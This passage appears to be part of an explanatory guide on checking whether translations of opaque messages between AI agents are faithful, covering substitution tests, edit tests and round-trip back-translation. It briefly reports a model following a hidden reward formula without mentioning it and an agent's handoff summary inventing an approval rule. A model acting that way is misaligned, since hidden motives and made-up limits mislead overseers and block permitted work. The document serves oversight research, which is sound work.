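Cheng and colleagues also tried cruder controls, which gave misleading results. When they replaced the cache with random numbers of matching mean and spread, the 8B model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from about 94 percent to almost nothing. A tester using only that control would have concluded that the message was vital, when the random numbers had actually broken the receiver. On medical exam questions, a cache of zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, while a mismatched real cache lowered it by only 0.4.

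Lowe and colleagues warned that a drop in performance after blanking a message doesn't show that the message was useful, because neural networks can fail on unfamiliar input. Their own formal definition of positive listening compares a message with a vector of zeros, so it can count a malfunction as listening. A real message from an unrelated situation is the safer main control.

To check that their controls could detect content, Cheng and colleagues built a task that the receiver could not solve alone. The sender saw four newly invented facts of the form "this name keeps that signal word", with the names and words made of random letters. The receiver saw only a question about which of four names kept a given word. With the right cache, the 8B model answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache from a similar but irrelevant list, it got 117 to 126 right, which is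 about chance. With another question's cache, it got 53 to 60 right, because it usually gave the answer that fitted the other question. When they also put the true list in the receiver's own prompt, the choice of cache made no measurable difference to its accuracy.

Cheng and colleagues ran the same task on the released version of Cache-to-Cache, the system that had beaten text by a few percent on accuracy. The receiver got 114 to 117 answers right with the correct message and 104 to 126 with a mismatched one, so the test detected no transfer of the private facts. They don't claim that this explains away the system's benchmark gains. But a substitution test on such facts would be pointless in that system, because the receiver does not appear to get them.

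The choice of mismatched message also affects the size of the measured effect. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) splits the two facts needed for a science question between two agents that exchange vectors. The receiver was right 72.6 percent of the time with no message, 80.8 percent with the right message and 46.8 percent with a message from another question. That other question always had a different answer, so a receiver that used the message would be steered towards a mistake. The 34-point gap between the right and mismatched messages is strong evidence that the receiver used them, but the right message raised accuracy by only 8.2 points over no message.

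Changing a single fact shows both that the message mattered and which part of it did. In a simpler task, Gazzaev and colleagues altered one fact on the sender's side and left the receiver's input unchanged. The receiver changed its answer in 89.4 percent of cases and gave the answer that fitted the new fact in 72.9 percent.

### The check, step by step

The tester first chooses situations in which the sender knows something that the receiver can't see or work out, and that should change the receiver's action. Pairs of situations that look identical to the receiver are the most useful. For a loader that sees the docks, K1 and K2 form such a pair, but K1 and K3 do not. Referential games meet this requirement by design, because without a message the receiver can only guess among the pictures. In other systems, the tester may have to hide information from the receiver, and the results may then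 not hold for the receiver in use, which has that information.

The next step is to measure *self-agreement*, which is how often the receiver repeats its action when it gets the same original message twice. This is often below 100 percent because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose a loader drives slowly after K1 nine times in ten and fast otherwise. Two runs agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so a translation that reproduces this behaviour perfectly will also agree with the original only 82 percent of the time. A translation that made the loader drive slowly every time would score 90 percent, but only by making the loader more predictable than the original did. The repeated runs need different random seeds. Zhang and Emu note that replaying an identical configuration reproduced the output bit for bit, which would make any receiver look perfectly consistent.

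The tester then runs control messages on the same situations: a real message from an unrelated situation, no message, and if possible a message with one fact changed. If the loader agrees with itself 82 percent of the time but only 30 percent of the time after an unrelated code, the test can easily tell good translations from bad ones. If it agrees 80 percent of the time after an unrelated code, the test can barely tell them apart. The self-agreement rate and the rate after an unrelated code also provide the scale for scoring a translation in the substitution test.

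Finally, the tester uses several runs per situation to separate the situations where the message has an effect from those where it doesn't. The tester should not keep a situation just because one run with the original differed from one run with a control. A loader that ignores the scout and agrees with itself 82 percent of the time will still differ in 18 percent of such comparisons, and the situations kept would all be noise. The runs used to choose situations should therefore not also be used for scoring. To declare that a message has no effect, the tester should fix a margin in advance and show that the whole interval falls inside it, as Cheng and colleagues did.

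### What is lost by dropping situations

Dropping the situations where the message had no effect makes the substitution test more sensitive, but the result then applies to fewer messages. If the message mattered in 60 of 400 situations, the result covers 15 percent of the traffic, and a report of the result should include that figure. The excluded messages may include some that a supervisor cares about. For example, a scout might warn that a crate is leaking, and the loader might carry on regardless. The supervisor would want an accurate translation of that warning because the loader ignored it.

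Some messages also have effects that the test does not record, such as the loader's later choice of shelf. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) defines positive listening more broadly, so that a receiver has still listened if it processes a message and then disregards it. Such a message could change what the receiver believes and affect an action much later. A message that is redundant today may also matter when conditions change, for example if the loader's cameras fail.

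Situations where the message has no effect on the receiver can still expose a bad translation. Suppose the loader has learned to ignore the scout's codes but still obeys English. Translator C's sentence would then send it to the south dock, although K1 had no influence on it. A faithful translation should leave the receiver's behaviour unchanged in these situations, so it is worth setting them aside and running some of them separately. The ones that aren't run can still be used for a reader-prediction test about what the sender saw, because that test doesn't depend on the receiver's reaction.

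## Giving the receiver the translation instead of the original

The substitution test starts with the situations in which the message mattered. The receiver's response to the code message serves as the reference, so nobody needs to read that message.

### Running the test

1. Save the receiver's state just before the message arrives. This includes its instructions, the conversation so far, whatever it can see, and its settings.
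2. Deliver the original message and record what the receiver does. Restore the state and repeat several times, with a different random seed each time.
3. Deliver the translation from the same state, in the same place and equally often.
4. Do the same with control messages. The most useful one is the translation of an unrelated message, because it is also in natural language and comes from the same translator.
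5. Compare the receiver's behaviour after the translation with its behaviour after the original. Self-agreement marks the top of the scale and the unrelated message marks the bottom.

*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* specifies that the test must hold fixed the receiver's context and weights, the prompt template, the procedure for choosing words, and everything the receiver computes afterwards. The message must also be the only route between the agents that changes. A second route is easy to miss. For example, if the scout also writes its codes to a shared log that the loader reads, the loader gets the original message no matter what the tester delivers.

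Small changes to the context can affect a receiver's answers more than the message does. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026) had a receiver answer multiple-choice questions again, either with the options reordered or with a message about another question. In all seven combinations of models and benchmarks, reordering the options turned more right answers into wrong ones than the irrelevant message did (159 against 47 for the smallest models on one benchmark).

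How a message is labeled also affects the receiver. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) replayed fixed histories of a game and varied only the current message. For the Qwen model, dummy text lowered the expected rate at which the agent switched moves by 7.4 points, but raised it by 8.2 when presented as the partner's message. So a translation should arrive with the same sender's name and formatting as the original.

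The two conditions also need the same budget, as in the protocol of *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026), a study of how messages affect agents that use tools. In the alien game, every character takes a second, so a plain English translation would use up the time the shorthand was meant to save. If the tester counted those seconds, the test would measure the translation's length rather than its meaning.

An easy check on the whole setup is to pass the original message through it and confirm that the receiver behaves as it normally does. Gazzaev and colleagues ran a similar check with their channel turned off and got exactly the unmodified model's predictions.

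### Actions, probabilities or reward

The receiver's actions are the natural default to compare because logs usually record them, the comparison requires no access to the model's internals, and an agreement rate is easy to explain. The tester has to decide in advance which differences count as a different action. Deleting a different file does, for example, but a change in the wording of a command's comment probably doesn't.

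*Action probabilities* can reveal shifts that a comparison of actions misses. Suppose a loader drives slowly with probability 0.9 after K1 and 0.6 after the translation. A tester who compares only the most common action will record perfect agreement. Comparing individual runs gives 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 58 percent agreement, against a self-agreement of 82 percent. The probabilities show the 30-point shift directly, and would also reveal a translation that made the loader drive slowly every time. But some models don't expose their probabilities, and an agent that reasons at length before it acts has no single probability to look up. In those cases, the tester has to estimate the probabilities from repeated runs.

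Task reward is a poor guide to faithfulness because changes in opposite directions cancel out, although it is presumably what the system's operator cares about and is unaffected by harmless differences in how the receiver reaches the goal. *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026) compared messages containing the sender's full reasoning with messages containing only its answer. On medical questions, a receiver running on Qwen3-4B that had started with a wrong answer corrected it 41 points more often after the full message. When it had started with the right answer, it kept it 38 points less often. The average of the two rates rose by only 1.7 points, with an interval from −4.3 to 7.8. Judged by that average, a translator that reduced every message to its answer would look nearly harmless.

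Reward can even favour an unfaithful translation. If the scout reports the wrong dock, a faithful translation sends the loader to the wrong dock, and a translator that corrects the mistake gets a higher reward. It makes sense to compare actions first, and then use reward to judge how much the disagreements hurt performance.

### Turning agreement into a score

Suppose a tester has 400 situations in which the message matters. The receiver repeats its own action 92 percent of the time. It takes the same action after the translation 84 percent of the time, and after the translation of an unrelated message 40 percent of the time. The adjusted score places the translation between the two reference rates:

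$$\frac{84-40}{92-40} = \frac{44}{52} \approx 85\%$$

The translation therefore recovers about 85 percent of the agreement that depends on getting the right message.

With 400 situations, the 84 percent has a sampling error of about 3.6 points either way (1.96 × √(0.84 × 0.16 / 400)). Dividing by the scale's length of 52 points makes this about 7 points on the adjusted score. Including the sampling errors of the other two rates widens the margin to about 8 points, for a range of roughly 76 to 93 percent. This calculation treats the three rates as independent, but they come from the same situations. A better method is to resample whole situations with replacement many times, recompute the score each time, and report the range that covers the middle 95 percent of the results.

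Average agreement can also be high when the translation fails on the messages that matter most. Suppose 40 of the 400 messages contained an exception, such as "use any dock except the one under repair", and the receiver matched its original action in 20 of those 40 situations and in 316 of the other 360. Agreement would be 50 percent on the exceptions and 88 percent on everything else, but the total would still be 336 out of 400, or 84 percent.

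The overall rate is a very poor measure of how well a translator preserves exceptions. If a translator dropped every exception but its translations otherwise worked as well as the originals, the receiver could get none of the 40 exception cases right and 92 percent of the other 360, or about 83 percent overall. The tester should therefore choose which groups to report separately, such as exceptions and warnings, before seeing any results. With 40 cases, the margin of error is about 15 points either way, which is wide but enough to distinguish 50 percent from 88 percent.

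Each group also needs its own reference rates. With the overall rates, the adjusted score for exceptions would be (50 − 40)/(92 − 40), or 19 percent. But the translation of an unrelated message will rarely contain the right exception, so the receiver's agreement after an unrelated message may be lower in this group. If it were 10 percent, the adjusted score would be 49 percent.

### Scoring the warehouse translators

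The warehouse loader always responds the same way to a given code, so its self-agreement is 100 percent. The table shows how often its behaviour after each translation matches its behaviour after the code.

| Translator | Dock and speed | Shelf, later | Dock and speed, sturdy crates only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (accurate) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B (omits the crate) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| C (states the opposite) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
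| D (invents the floor) | 100% | 50% | 100% |

B never mentions the crate, so the loader always drives fast, which is right for sturdy crates but wrong for fragile ones. If every crate in the test were sturdy, the test could not distinguish B from A. D also passes unless the tester counts the shelf.

D's translations agree with the original on the shelf choice 50 percent of the time, but so does an unrelated translation, because the loader puts every crate on the lower shelf after any of D's translations. The adjusted score is therefore zero, which is correct because D's translations contain no information about the shelf. With an unrelated code as the control, the control's agreement would have been 33 percent and the adjusted score 25 percent. This is a reason to translate the unrelated message with the same translator.

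### Early tests in games

The driving game in *Translating Neuralese* is an early example, in which English was translated into the agents' code. Andreas and colleagues held out 100 recorded games between people. In each test they replayed one driver's moves and typed messages exactly, translated the messages into vectors, and had a trained agent drive the other car. They compared choosing the vector at random, choosing the one most likely to go with the phrase (direct translation), and choosing by matching beliefs.

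| Pair | Translation | Reward | Games completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and replayed human | random | 1.35 | 64% |
| Agent and replayed human | direct | 1.49 | 67% |
| Agent and replayed human | belief matching | 1.54 | 67% |
| Two agents with a shared code | none | 1.93 | 71% |

Direct translation recovers about a quarter of the difference in reward between random translation and a shared code, and belief matching recovers about a third. These fractions probably understate both methods, because the replayed human ignored everything the agent sent and could not swerve, so even a perfect translator might not have reached the shared code's 1.93. The completion rates are too close to rank the methods, since 100 games give a margin of about 9 points either way. Two people playing together completed 77 percent of their games.

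In 2019, Mul and colleagues sent the learner messages in the agents' own code instead of English. The guide's messages were two symbols long, drawn from an alphabet of three, so only nine were possible. They recorded which action tended to go with each message, then took over the guide's channel. Repeating one message four times made the learner turn around on the spot, and a longer sequence made it walk in a loop. They then sent 500 messages chosen at random from those strongly associated with a particular action and counted how often the learner took that action, a rate they called *obedience*. The earlier figures of 76 and 72 percent are for a room with a single object and a room with distracting objects, respectively.

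The disobedience rate of 24 to 28 percent may overstate how often the dictionary was wrong, because the learner could still see the room and a random message often contradicted what it saw. The researchers also didn't report how often the learner would have taken the same action after some other message, so the figures have no baseline. Even when the learner obeyed, its action couldn't establish what the message meant. The guide's messages also depended on whether the target object was ahead, to the left or to the right, so "turn left" and "the object is on your left" would both predict the same move.

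A person can take the place of the receiver. Cope and McBurney (2024), in *Learning Translations*, built an agent that translated its own learned code into three commands: accelerate, turn clockwise and turn anti-clockwise. A player steered a car to a goal they could not identify, guided only by the commands. The game switched at random between this agent, one that had learned by imitation, and one that sent random commands, and the player didn't know which was active. Only the translating agent helped the player reach the goal faster. The players were apparently the researchers themselves, but the random commands make a good control, and the game updated every agent's commands at the same slow rate so that the random ones wouldn't stand out.

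### Replacing messages between language models

Recent experiments have replaced messages between language-model agents, though the original messages were already readable. *Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) studied agents that pool evidence to answer a question. When a language model paraphrased the evidence sentences before they reached the receiver, accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original. When the receiver got the sender's own restatement of the same evidence, accuracy fell by 35 to 51 points. Some restatements were faithful, but others added a verdict, reversed a hazard or attached evidence about a different option. Between 59 and 73 percent of the restatements came from a sender that was backing a wrong answer at the time.

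These results suggest that rewording alone reduces a language-model receiver's performance very little, so a large drop in a substitution test probably reflects a change in content. The researchers checked the length of their paraphrases and kept the numbers, but they did not check the meaning, so a few paraphrasing errors might account for part of the small effect.

Converting messages between formats is closer to translation. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) passed a brief containing twelve facts through six agents in turn, each of which rewrote it in a set format such as prose, JSON (a structured data format) or key-value pairs. With a strong model, a reader of the last version could still answer at least 97 percent of questions about the facts in every format. With a model of only 1.5 billion parameters, the figure fell to between 61 and 82 percent. Only 1 percent of that model's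 JSON messages were malformed, so a well-formed message can still lose content. Zeng scored answers to questions, but an agent that can answer a question about a deadline may still not act on it, so a substitution test would have to check the agent's actions separately.

### Bad translations that pass

**The receiver fills in the gaps.** A loader that can read the crate's label will drive slowly even after B's "North dock is free". Language models are good at this sort of inference, and a long conversation often reveals what the translation omits. Showing that the message as a whole matters doesn't rule this out, because the receiver may need the message to learn about the dock but not about the crate. To check each fact, the tester deletes it from a translation that works and runs the test again. If agreement doesn't fall, the test situations can't show whether a translator conveys that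 fact. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) uses a design that helps here, running the receiver with and without its own evidence, and with and without the message. Removing the evidence shows what the translation conveys by itself, but the result then applies to a receiver with less information than the real one.

**The receiver does the right thing for the wrong reason.** Translator D makes the loader drive slowly because of an imaginary wet floor. Adding more situations with fragile crates won't reveal this, since a loader that can't see the floor will act on the translation every time. The tester needs an action that depends on the crate itself, such as the choice of shelf. If the receiver is a language model, the tester can also copy it after each message, once with the original and once with the translation, and ask both copies the same questions ("Is the crate fragile?").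 Discarding the copies afterward keeps the questions from influencing the run. The answers are useful evidence but don't prove what drove the action.

Replacing the original message with its translation may affect only what the receiver does after its first action. To detect this, the tester can let each run continue to the end of the task. Random differences build up over a long run, though, so whole sequences of actions will rarely match even when the message is the same. It is more practical to pick a few later decisions in advance and measure self-agreement on each one.

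Replacing a single message can also understate a channel's effect over a whole conversation. In the replay study of dummy text, communication changed the Granite model's behaviour by 73.5 points over full games, and the researchers think this probably depended on accumulated interaction, not just the latest message. A tester can replace every message in the run, but should translate each one from the original, not from an earlier translation. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) found that when agents passed notes along a chain, most of the loss came from summarising summaries. That loss disappeared when they wrote each summary from the full record.

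**A translator can pass this test without decoding the message.** A language model that translates a log usually sees more than the messages. If the order sheet lists wine glasses, the model may write "crate is fragile" next to K1 based on the order sheet alone. The loader then behaves exactly as it does after K1, so the translator passes. To detect this, the tester swaps K1 for K2 and keeps everything else the translator sees the same. If the translation still contains "fragile", the word came from the order sheet. Translating the message with no context avoids the problem, but may be too hard for terse codes. Cope and McBurney's agents also translated incoming messages, using the receiver's own observations as an input. This is sensible for a teammate, but makes it harder to tell how much of the translation came from the message.

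### Good translations that fail

The main cause of false alarms is a receiver that has never learned natural language. If the loader was trained only on the four codes, "North dock is free, crate is fragile" is meaningless input, and the loader will do badly with both A and C. Before testing any translator, it helps to send the receiver a few plain English messages, written by a person, that have an obvious right response. If it fails on those, low agreement with a translation is no evidence about whether the translation is faithful.

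There are three ways around the problem, and each changes what the test measures. The tester can turn the English back into code and deliver that, but a failure may then come from the back-translation. A person or a language model can stand in for the receiver, but the result describes a different receiver. The tester can also train a copy of the receiver to follow English, but that English has to come from somewhere other than the translator. A loader trained on C's output would learn that "south" means north and "sturdy" means fragile, so C would score 100 percent despite these errors.

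Even when the receiver can read English, the test can give milder false alarms, for example when a translation is much longer than the messages the receiver usually gets. A useful control is to also give the receiver another model's paraphrase of the translation. If agreement changes a lot between the two wordings, the test is measuring something other than meaning.

### Editing one fact

A high agreement rate doesn't show which parts of a translation are right. In an *edit test*, the tester checks one claim at a time by changing it in the translation and seeing whether the receiver's behaviour changes to match.

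In the warehouse, the tester could change "fragile" to "sturdy" in A's translation of K1, and the loader should then behave as it does after K2. But if the loader reads the edited English directly, the test provides little evidence about the translator. For example, C's translation of K1 names the south dock. If the tester changes "south" to "north", the loader will go north because it follows English instructions, whatever the code meant.

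An edited translation has to be converted back into code before the receiver can act on it. Suppose each translator comes with a back-translator that reverses its table. C's edited sentence, "North dock is free, crate is sturdy", becomes K3, and C fails because the loader drives south instead of north. D is harder to catch. Changing "wet" to "dry" produces K2, and the loader speeds up, as expected on a dry floor, but it also moves the crate to the lower shelf, which has nothing to do with the floor. B passes when the tester edits the dock, but the test can't reveal that B left out the crate, because B's translation has no claim about the crate to edit.

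An edit test also needs controls. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) includes one for *handoff summaries*, the notes that a long-running agent writes for its successor when it runs out of room for its history. In one case, an agent's summary turned a rejection into a rule that it needed approval to publish, though the record contained no such rule. The successor asked for confirmation in all 4 runs with the original summary and in all 4 after a neutral edit, so editing alone did not change its behaviour. When the researchers rewrote the relevant sentences to say that publishing needed no approval, it asked in none of the runs. They ran each version only 4 times.

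The receiver's behaviour should also change to what the edit implies, since a confused receiver will change its answer too. For the experiment in which Gazzaev and colleagues altered one fact, the figure to report is therefore the share of answers that fitted the new fact, not the larger share that changed at all. An edit can also persist through several agents. Zeng replaced one person's name halfway along the chain of small models, and the wrong name was still there three agents later in 83 to 100 percent of chains, depending on the format, with no detectable damage to the other eleven facts.

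#### From rabbit to mouse

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained a translator that turns the vectors inside a model into English, together with a back-translator that turns the English back into a vector. They ran two edit tests through the back-translator. The vectors are a model's internal state, not messages to another agent, but the procedure would be much the same for agents that exchange vectors.

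The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. Without intervention, the model ended the second line with "rabbit". The translation of its internal vector at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. The researchers replaced every rabbit-related word in the translation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted the original and edited translations back into vectors, took the difference, and added it to the model's actual vector.

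Once the added vector was at least half as long as the original, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common ones. The researchers report that the edit succeeded about half the time, and they say in the appendix that fewer than 80 percent of the completions ended in "mouse" or "house". Some of the rest were garbled.

A stricter version of the experiment is more relevant to messages between agents, because a substitution test gives the receiver only the new message, not a mixture of old and new. When the researchers completely replaced the vector with the one made from the edited translation, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, where the translator was trained at the layer in which earlier work had located the planning. The failure on Opus might therefore be due to the choice of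 layer, or to a plan spread over several vectors, rather than to a wrong translation.

#### From reward to penalty

The rabbit edit has another weakness, which the researchers point out. The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the added vector might have made the model more likely to write "mouse" with no plan involved.

Their other edit avoids this. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The translation of its vector at the end of the formula did refer to the reward, and the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" throughout. Neither word names a number, but odd answers became more common than after adding a random vector, and every answer was still a number. The researchers averaged the edit over five translations of the same vector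 and repeated the procedure ten times. They report the increase as a curve, not as one success rate.

The reward edit is better evidence that the translation captured something the model was using, but it is fragile. The rate of even answers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reliably reproduce the setup through Anthropic's public interface.

Neither edit shows that the rest of the translation is faithful. The rabbit translation also quoted lines of verse that were not in the prompt, and the edit still worked. The researchers changed all the rabbit-related words together, including those inside the invented quotations, so a reader can't tell which changes mattered. Someone who wants to rely on a particular sentence has to edit that sentence alone and compare the effect with that of a neutral edit of similar length.

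## Translating back and comparing with the original

A tester can also check a translation without running the receiver, by using a back-translator like the one Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used for their edits. If an English sentence contains everything in a code message, a back-translator that sees only the sentence should be able to reproduce the message. People who can't read a foreign language often check a translation program this way, by translating a sentence into the language and back.

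### Running the test

1. Collect messages that neither the translator nor the back-translator met in training.
2. Translate each message into natural language.
3. Delete any part of the original code that the translation quotes. A sentence such as "@L12gA means a gentle tone for 12 seconds" would let the back-translator simply copy the code.
4. Give the back-translator the sentence and nothing else (no log and no description of the situation).
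5. Compare the returned message with the original, using a measure chosen in advance.
6. Run the back-translator again with no sentence, to see how often it gets the message right by guessing.

In the warehouse, guessing gives a score of 25 percent. If the scout instead sent K1 four times in five, a back-translator could score 80 percent by always answering K1. The guessing rate therefore counts as zero on the scale, as the score for an unrelated message does in the substitution test. A raw score of 50 percent in the warehouse becomes (50 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 33 percent.

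### Comparing symbols, vectors and shorthand

For learned symbols, the tester can count exact matches. The agents that Levy and colleagues trained could produce 64⁶, or about 69 billion, different strings of six symbols, so a lucky match is unlikely unless the agents use a few strings most of the time. Counting matching positions is more lenient but can give undeserved credit. The string for the table with the laptop contains s40 three times, so a back-translator that wrote s40 everywhere would get three positions right regardless of the translation.

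Two vectors will practically never be identical, so the tester measures the distance between them. The usual score is the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\mu\|^2}$$

Here $h$ is the original vector, $\hat{h}$ is the vector the back-translator returns, and $\mu$ is the average of all the originals. The numerator is the average squared distance between the original and the returned vector. The denominator is what that distance would be if the back-translator always returned $\mu$. Perfect reconstruction gives 1, always returning $\mu$ gives 0, and anything worse gives a negative score. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an FVE of 0.70 for a translator of vectors from inside a Qwen model.

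Suppose the warehouse scout sends two numbers instead of a code. The first is 3 if the north dock is free and −3 if the south dock is. The second is 1 for a fragile crate and −1 for a sturdy one. The average vector is (0, 0), and every original vector is at a squared distance of 9 + 1 = 10 from it. Translator B turns (3, 1) into "North dock is free". The best guess from that sentence is (3, 0), which has a squared error of 1, so B's FVE is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. B omits one of the scout's two facts but still scores very well, because the crate's number is smaller in magnitude. If the scout used 3 and −3 for the crate and 1 and −1 for the dock, the same sentence would score 0.1.

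FVE also depends on which average is used. Suppose the messages come from two warehouses, and a third number in each message is 10 for one warehouse and −10 for the other. A translation that names only the warehouse would then score 1 − 10/110, or about 0.91. Calculating the average separately for each warehouse lowers the score to 0. Either way, FVE depends on how large the numbers are, not on what the receiver does with them. A tester who has the receiver should also compare how it behaves when given the original vector and the returned one.

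Requiring an exact match is too strict for shorthand. If the original is "@L12gA" and the back-translator returns "@Lg12A", the test counts this as a failure, although a team-mate would probably read both the same way. Somers (2005) notes in *Round-Trip Translation*, a critical study of the method for human languages, that even two human translators would not return a text word for word. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) deal with this in *M-GATE*, a benchmark of language models, by writing down beforehand the meaning that each round trip must preserve, so "raining heavily" gets full marks as a back-translation of "raining cats and dogs".

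General-purpose similarity scores tend to rate sentences as similar even when their meanings differ in important ways. In one example from *SemMT* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2021), a standard model for comparing sentences rated two sentences 93 percent similar although one had "at least" where the other had "at most". An agent that confuses those two could do real damage. Cao and colleagues instead converted the sentences to *regular expressions*, which are formal patterns that a program can compare exactly. They report finding 213 mistranslations by Google's translator this way, against 173 with other similarity measures. About 17 percent of the sentences in their large collections contained a quantity or logical relation of this kind, and the share in agent shorthand is probably much higher.

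So for shorthand the tester should compare facts. In the message about the tone, these are how many faces, which side first, how loud, how long, and what to do afterwards. M-GATE's trips start and end in English, but a trip that starts from agent shorthand ends in shorthand, which nobody can read. One way around this is to give the original to one copy of the receiver and the returned shorthand to another, then ask both the same questions or compare what they do next.

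### Who translates back

The result depends heavily on how the back-translator learned the code. One trained together with the translator learns how the translator uses words, even if that differs from their ordinary meanings. An independent back-translator learned the code some other way, so it has to rely on the ordinary meanings. The table gives the share of warehouse codes that are unchanged after being translated and translated back.

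| Translator | Back-translator trained together with it | Independent back-translator |
|---|---|---|
| A (accurate) | 100% | 100% |
| B (omits the crate) | 50% | 50% |
| C (states the opposite) | 100% | 0% |
| D (invents the floor) | 100% | 50% |

Translator C writes "south" whenever the north dock is free. A back-translator trained with C learns this and returns K1 every time, while an independent one reads "South dock is free, crate is sturdy" and returns K4. A back-translator trained with D learns that "wet" stands for a fragile crate. An independent one can tell only that the north dock is free, so it has to guess between K1 and K2. In the version with two numbers, the independent back-translator returns (−3, −1) for (3, 1), a squared distance of 40, and C's FVE falls from 1 to −3.

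Training a translator and back-translator together does not push the translator to use words in their ordinary sense. There are 24 ways to pair the four codes with A's four sentences, and all of them score 100 percent once a back-translator has learned the pairing, though only one is correct. This problem matters most for translators trained on the round-trip score itself, as in Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*.

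An independent back-translator is hard to find because nobody speaks the code. If the tester controls what the sender sees, the sender can translate back instead. The tester sets up the situation that the translation describes and records the message that the sender produces. When the scout sees a free south dock and a sturdy crate, it sends K4, so translation C fails. For translation D, the tester has to pick the crate at random, because the translation doesn't mention it.

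If the tester can't control the sender's situation, people can describe situations from the logs, and a model can learn to produce the agents' messages from those descriptions. The model will do badly if people and agents mention different things, which is the problem Andreas and colleagues raised about human phrases.

Training the two models separately doesn't guarantee independence either. If the floor was wet in the logs whenever a crate was fragile, two models trained on those logs could both treat K1 as referring to a wet floor, and D would score 100 percent. M-GATE uses one language model in both directions, with a fresh request for each. This keeps the back-translator from seeing the translator's context, but it doesn't help if the model misinterprets a message the same way both times.

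### What research on human languages found

Most evidence about round-trip translation comes from human languages, where a bilingual person can check the intermediate text. Somers objected that errors can cancel out. A free online program translated "tit for tat" into meaningless Portuguese, "melharuco para o tat", and then back into "tit for tat" exactly. Translating back can also introduce errors when the first translation was good. "Select this link to look at our home page" became quite acceptable Italian but came back as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page".

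Such cases did not average out over longer texts when Somers ran four texts of about 100 sentences each through five programs. Somers compared the score of each outward translation with the score of its round trip. The correlation was −0.04 with BLEU and 0.61 with the F-score, another word-matching measure. Somers judged even 0.61 far too low to be useful. On two of the four texts, the program with the best outward translation came fourth or fifth on the round trip. When these programs couldn't analyse a sentence, they translated it word by word, and the return trip restored many of the original words, so the worst translations could score well.

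A sentence can score well on both measures by matching words even when it makes no sense, and Somers acknowledged that human ratings might give a different answer. Aiken and Park (2010), in *The Efficacy of Round-trip Translation for MT Evaluation*, had a native English speaker rate ten passages that had been translated into Korean and back. Each passage was translated into Korean once by Google's translator and once by a fluent Korean speaker, and Google translated both versions back into English. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.65, and Aiken and Park concluded that round-trip quality predicts one-way quality.

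That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. With ten passages, a correlation of 0.65 has a 95 percent interval from about 0.03 to 0.91. Both routes also shared the translation from Korean back into English, so the ratings could agree because some passages are harder to translate in that direction. A supervisor who relies on round trips needs to know how good the translation into Korean is, and nobody in this experiment rated the Korean.

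Newer systems give more reason for optimism. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) tested Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Qwen3-235B, each with and without a reasoning mode. The models translated English texts into seven languages, including Japanese, Russian and Spanish, and back. Another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, compared each returned text with the original. It deducted 1 point for awkward wording, 5 for a change of meaning and 25 for a complete loss of meaning. The passing score was 80.

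The researchers then compared each model's pass rate with its rating on LMArena, a site where people vote on models' answers. The rank correlation was 0.94, while two established multilingual benchmarks, one of mathematics problems and one of factual questions, had correlations of −0.09 and −0.26 with the same ratings. With six configurations, a correlation of 0.94 means that the two rankings differ by a single swap of neighbours. Six of the 720 possible orders match at least that closely, so the probability of such a match between unrelated rankings is 0.008, as reported.

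This is decent evidence that round trips can rank strong models, though Skorobogat and colleagues present the correlations as an indication of direction, not as standalone tests. It says less about single translations, because LMArena voters rate answers to all sorts of requests and most never see a translation. The pass mark is also generous, since a text with four changes of meaning still passes with 80 out of 100.

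Skorobogat and colleagues also tried to address the old objections. They wrote 60 sentences with idioms, ambiguous words and misleading grammar, and translated each through eight chains of four languages and back into English. The models ranked much as they had on the main benchmark, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96 depending on the category of text. But both rankings come from round-trip scores, so comparing them can't reveal errors that cancel out in both.

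When they read the outputs, they found that strong models often carried an awkward phrase through to the end instead of repairing it. They find this reassuring, because a model that quietly repaired mistakes would hide them. With idioms, though, carrying the phrase through could also hide a mistake, because a literal translation followed by a literal return can restore the original. This happened with "tit for tat", but evidently not often, since idioms had the lowest pass rate of the five types, at 35 percent.

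Burkert and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with 100 English sentences, 29 languages and 53 models. They checked their automatic judges against three professional linguists on 300 round trips, and the average scores of the two groups correlated at 0.78. The linguists saw the English at both ends but not the text in between, so this check validates only the comparison step. The researchers say they can't rule out luck or errors that cancel out. They also can't tell which direction of translation caused a failure, and since every trip starts from English, the results don't cover translation in general.

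### Why the evidence carries over only in part

A language model learned English and Japanese largely from text that people wrote for one another, so the Japanese word for "north" doesn't depend on how the model translates it. The model could still make the same mistake in both directions, but it can't easily give a word a new meaning. An agent code usually has no such outside text. If the translator and back-translator learned the code from each other, nothing on the code side prevents them from swapping "north" and "south".

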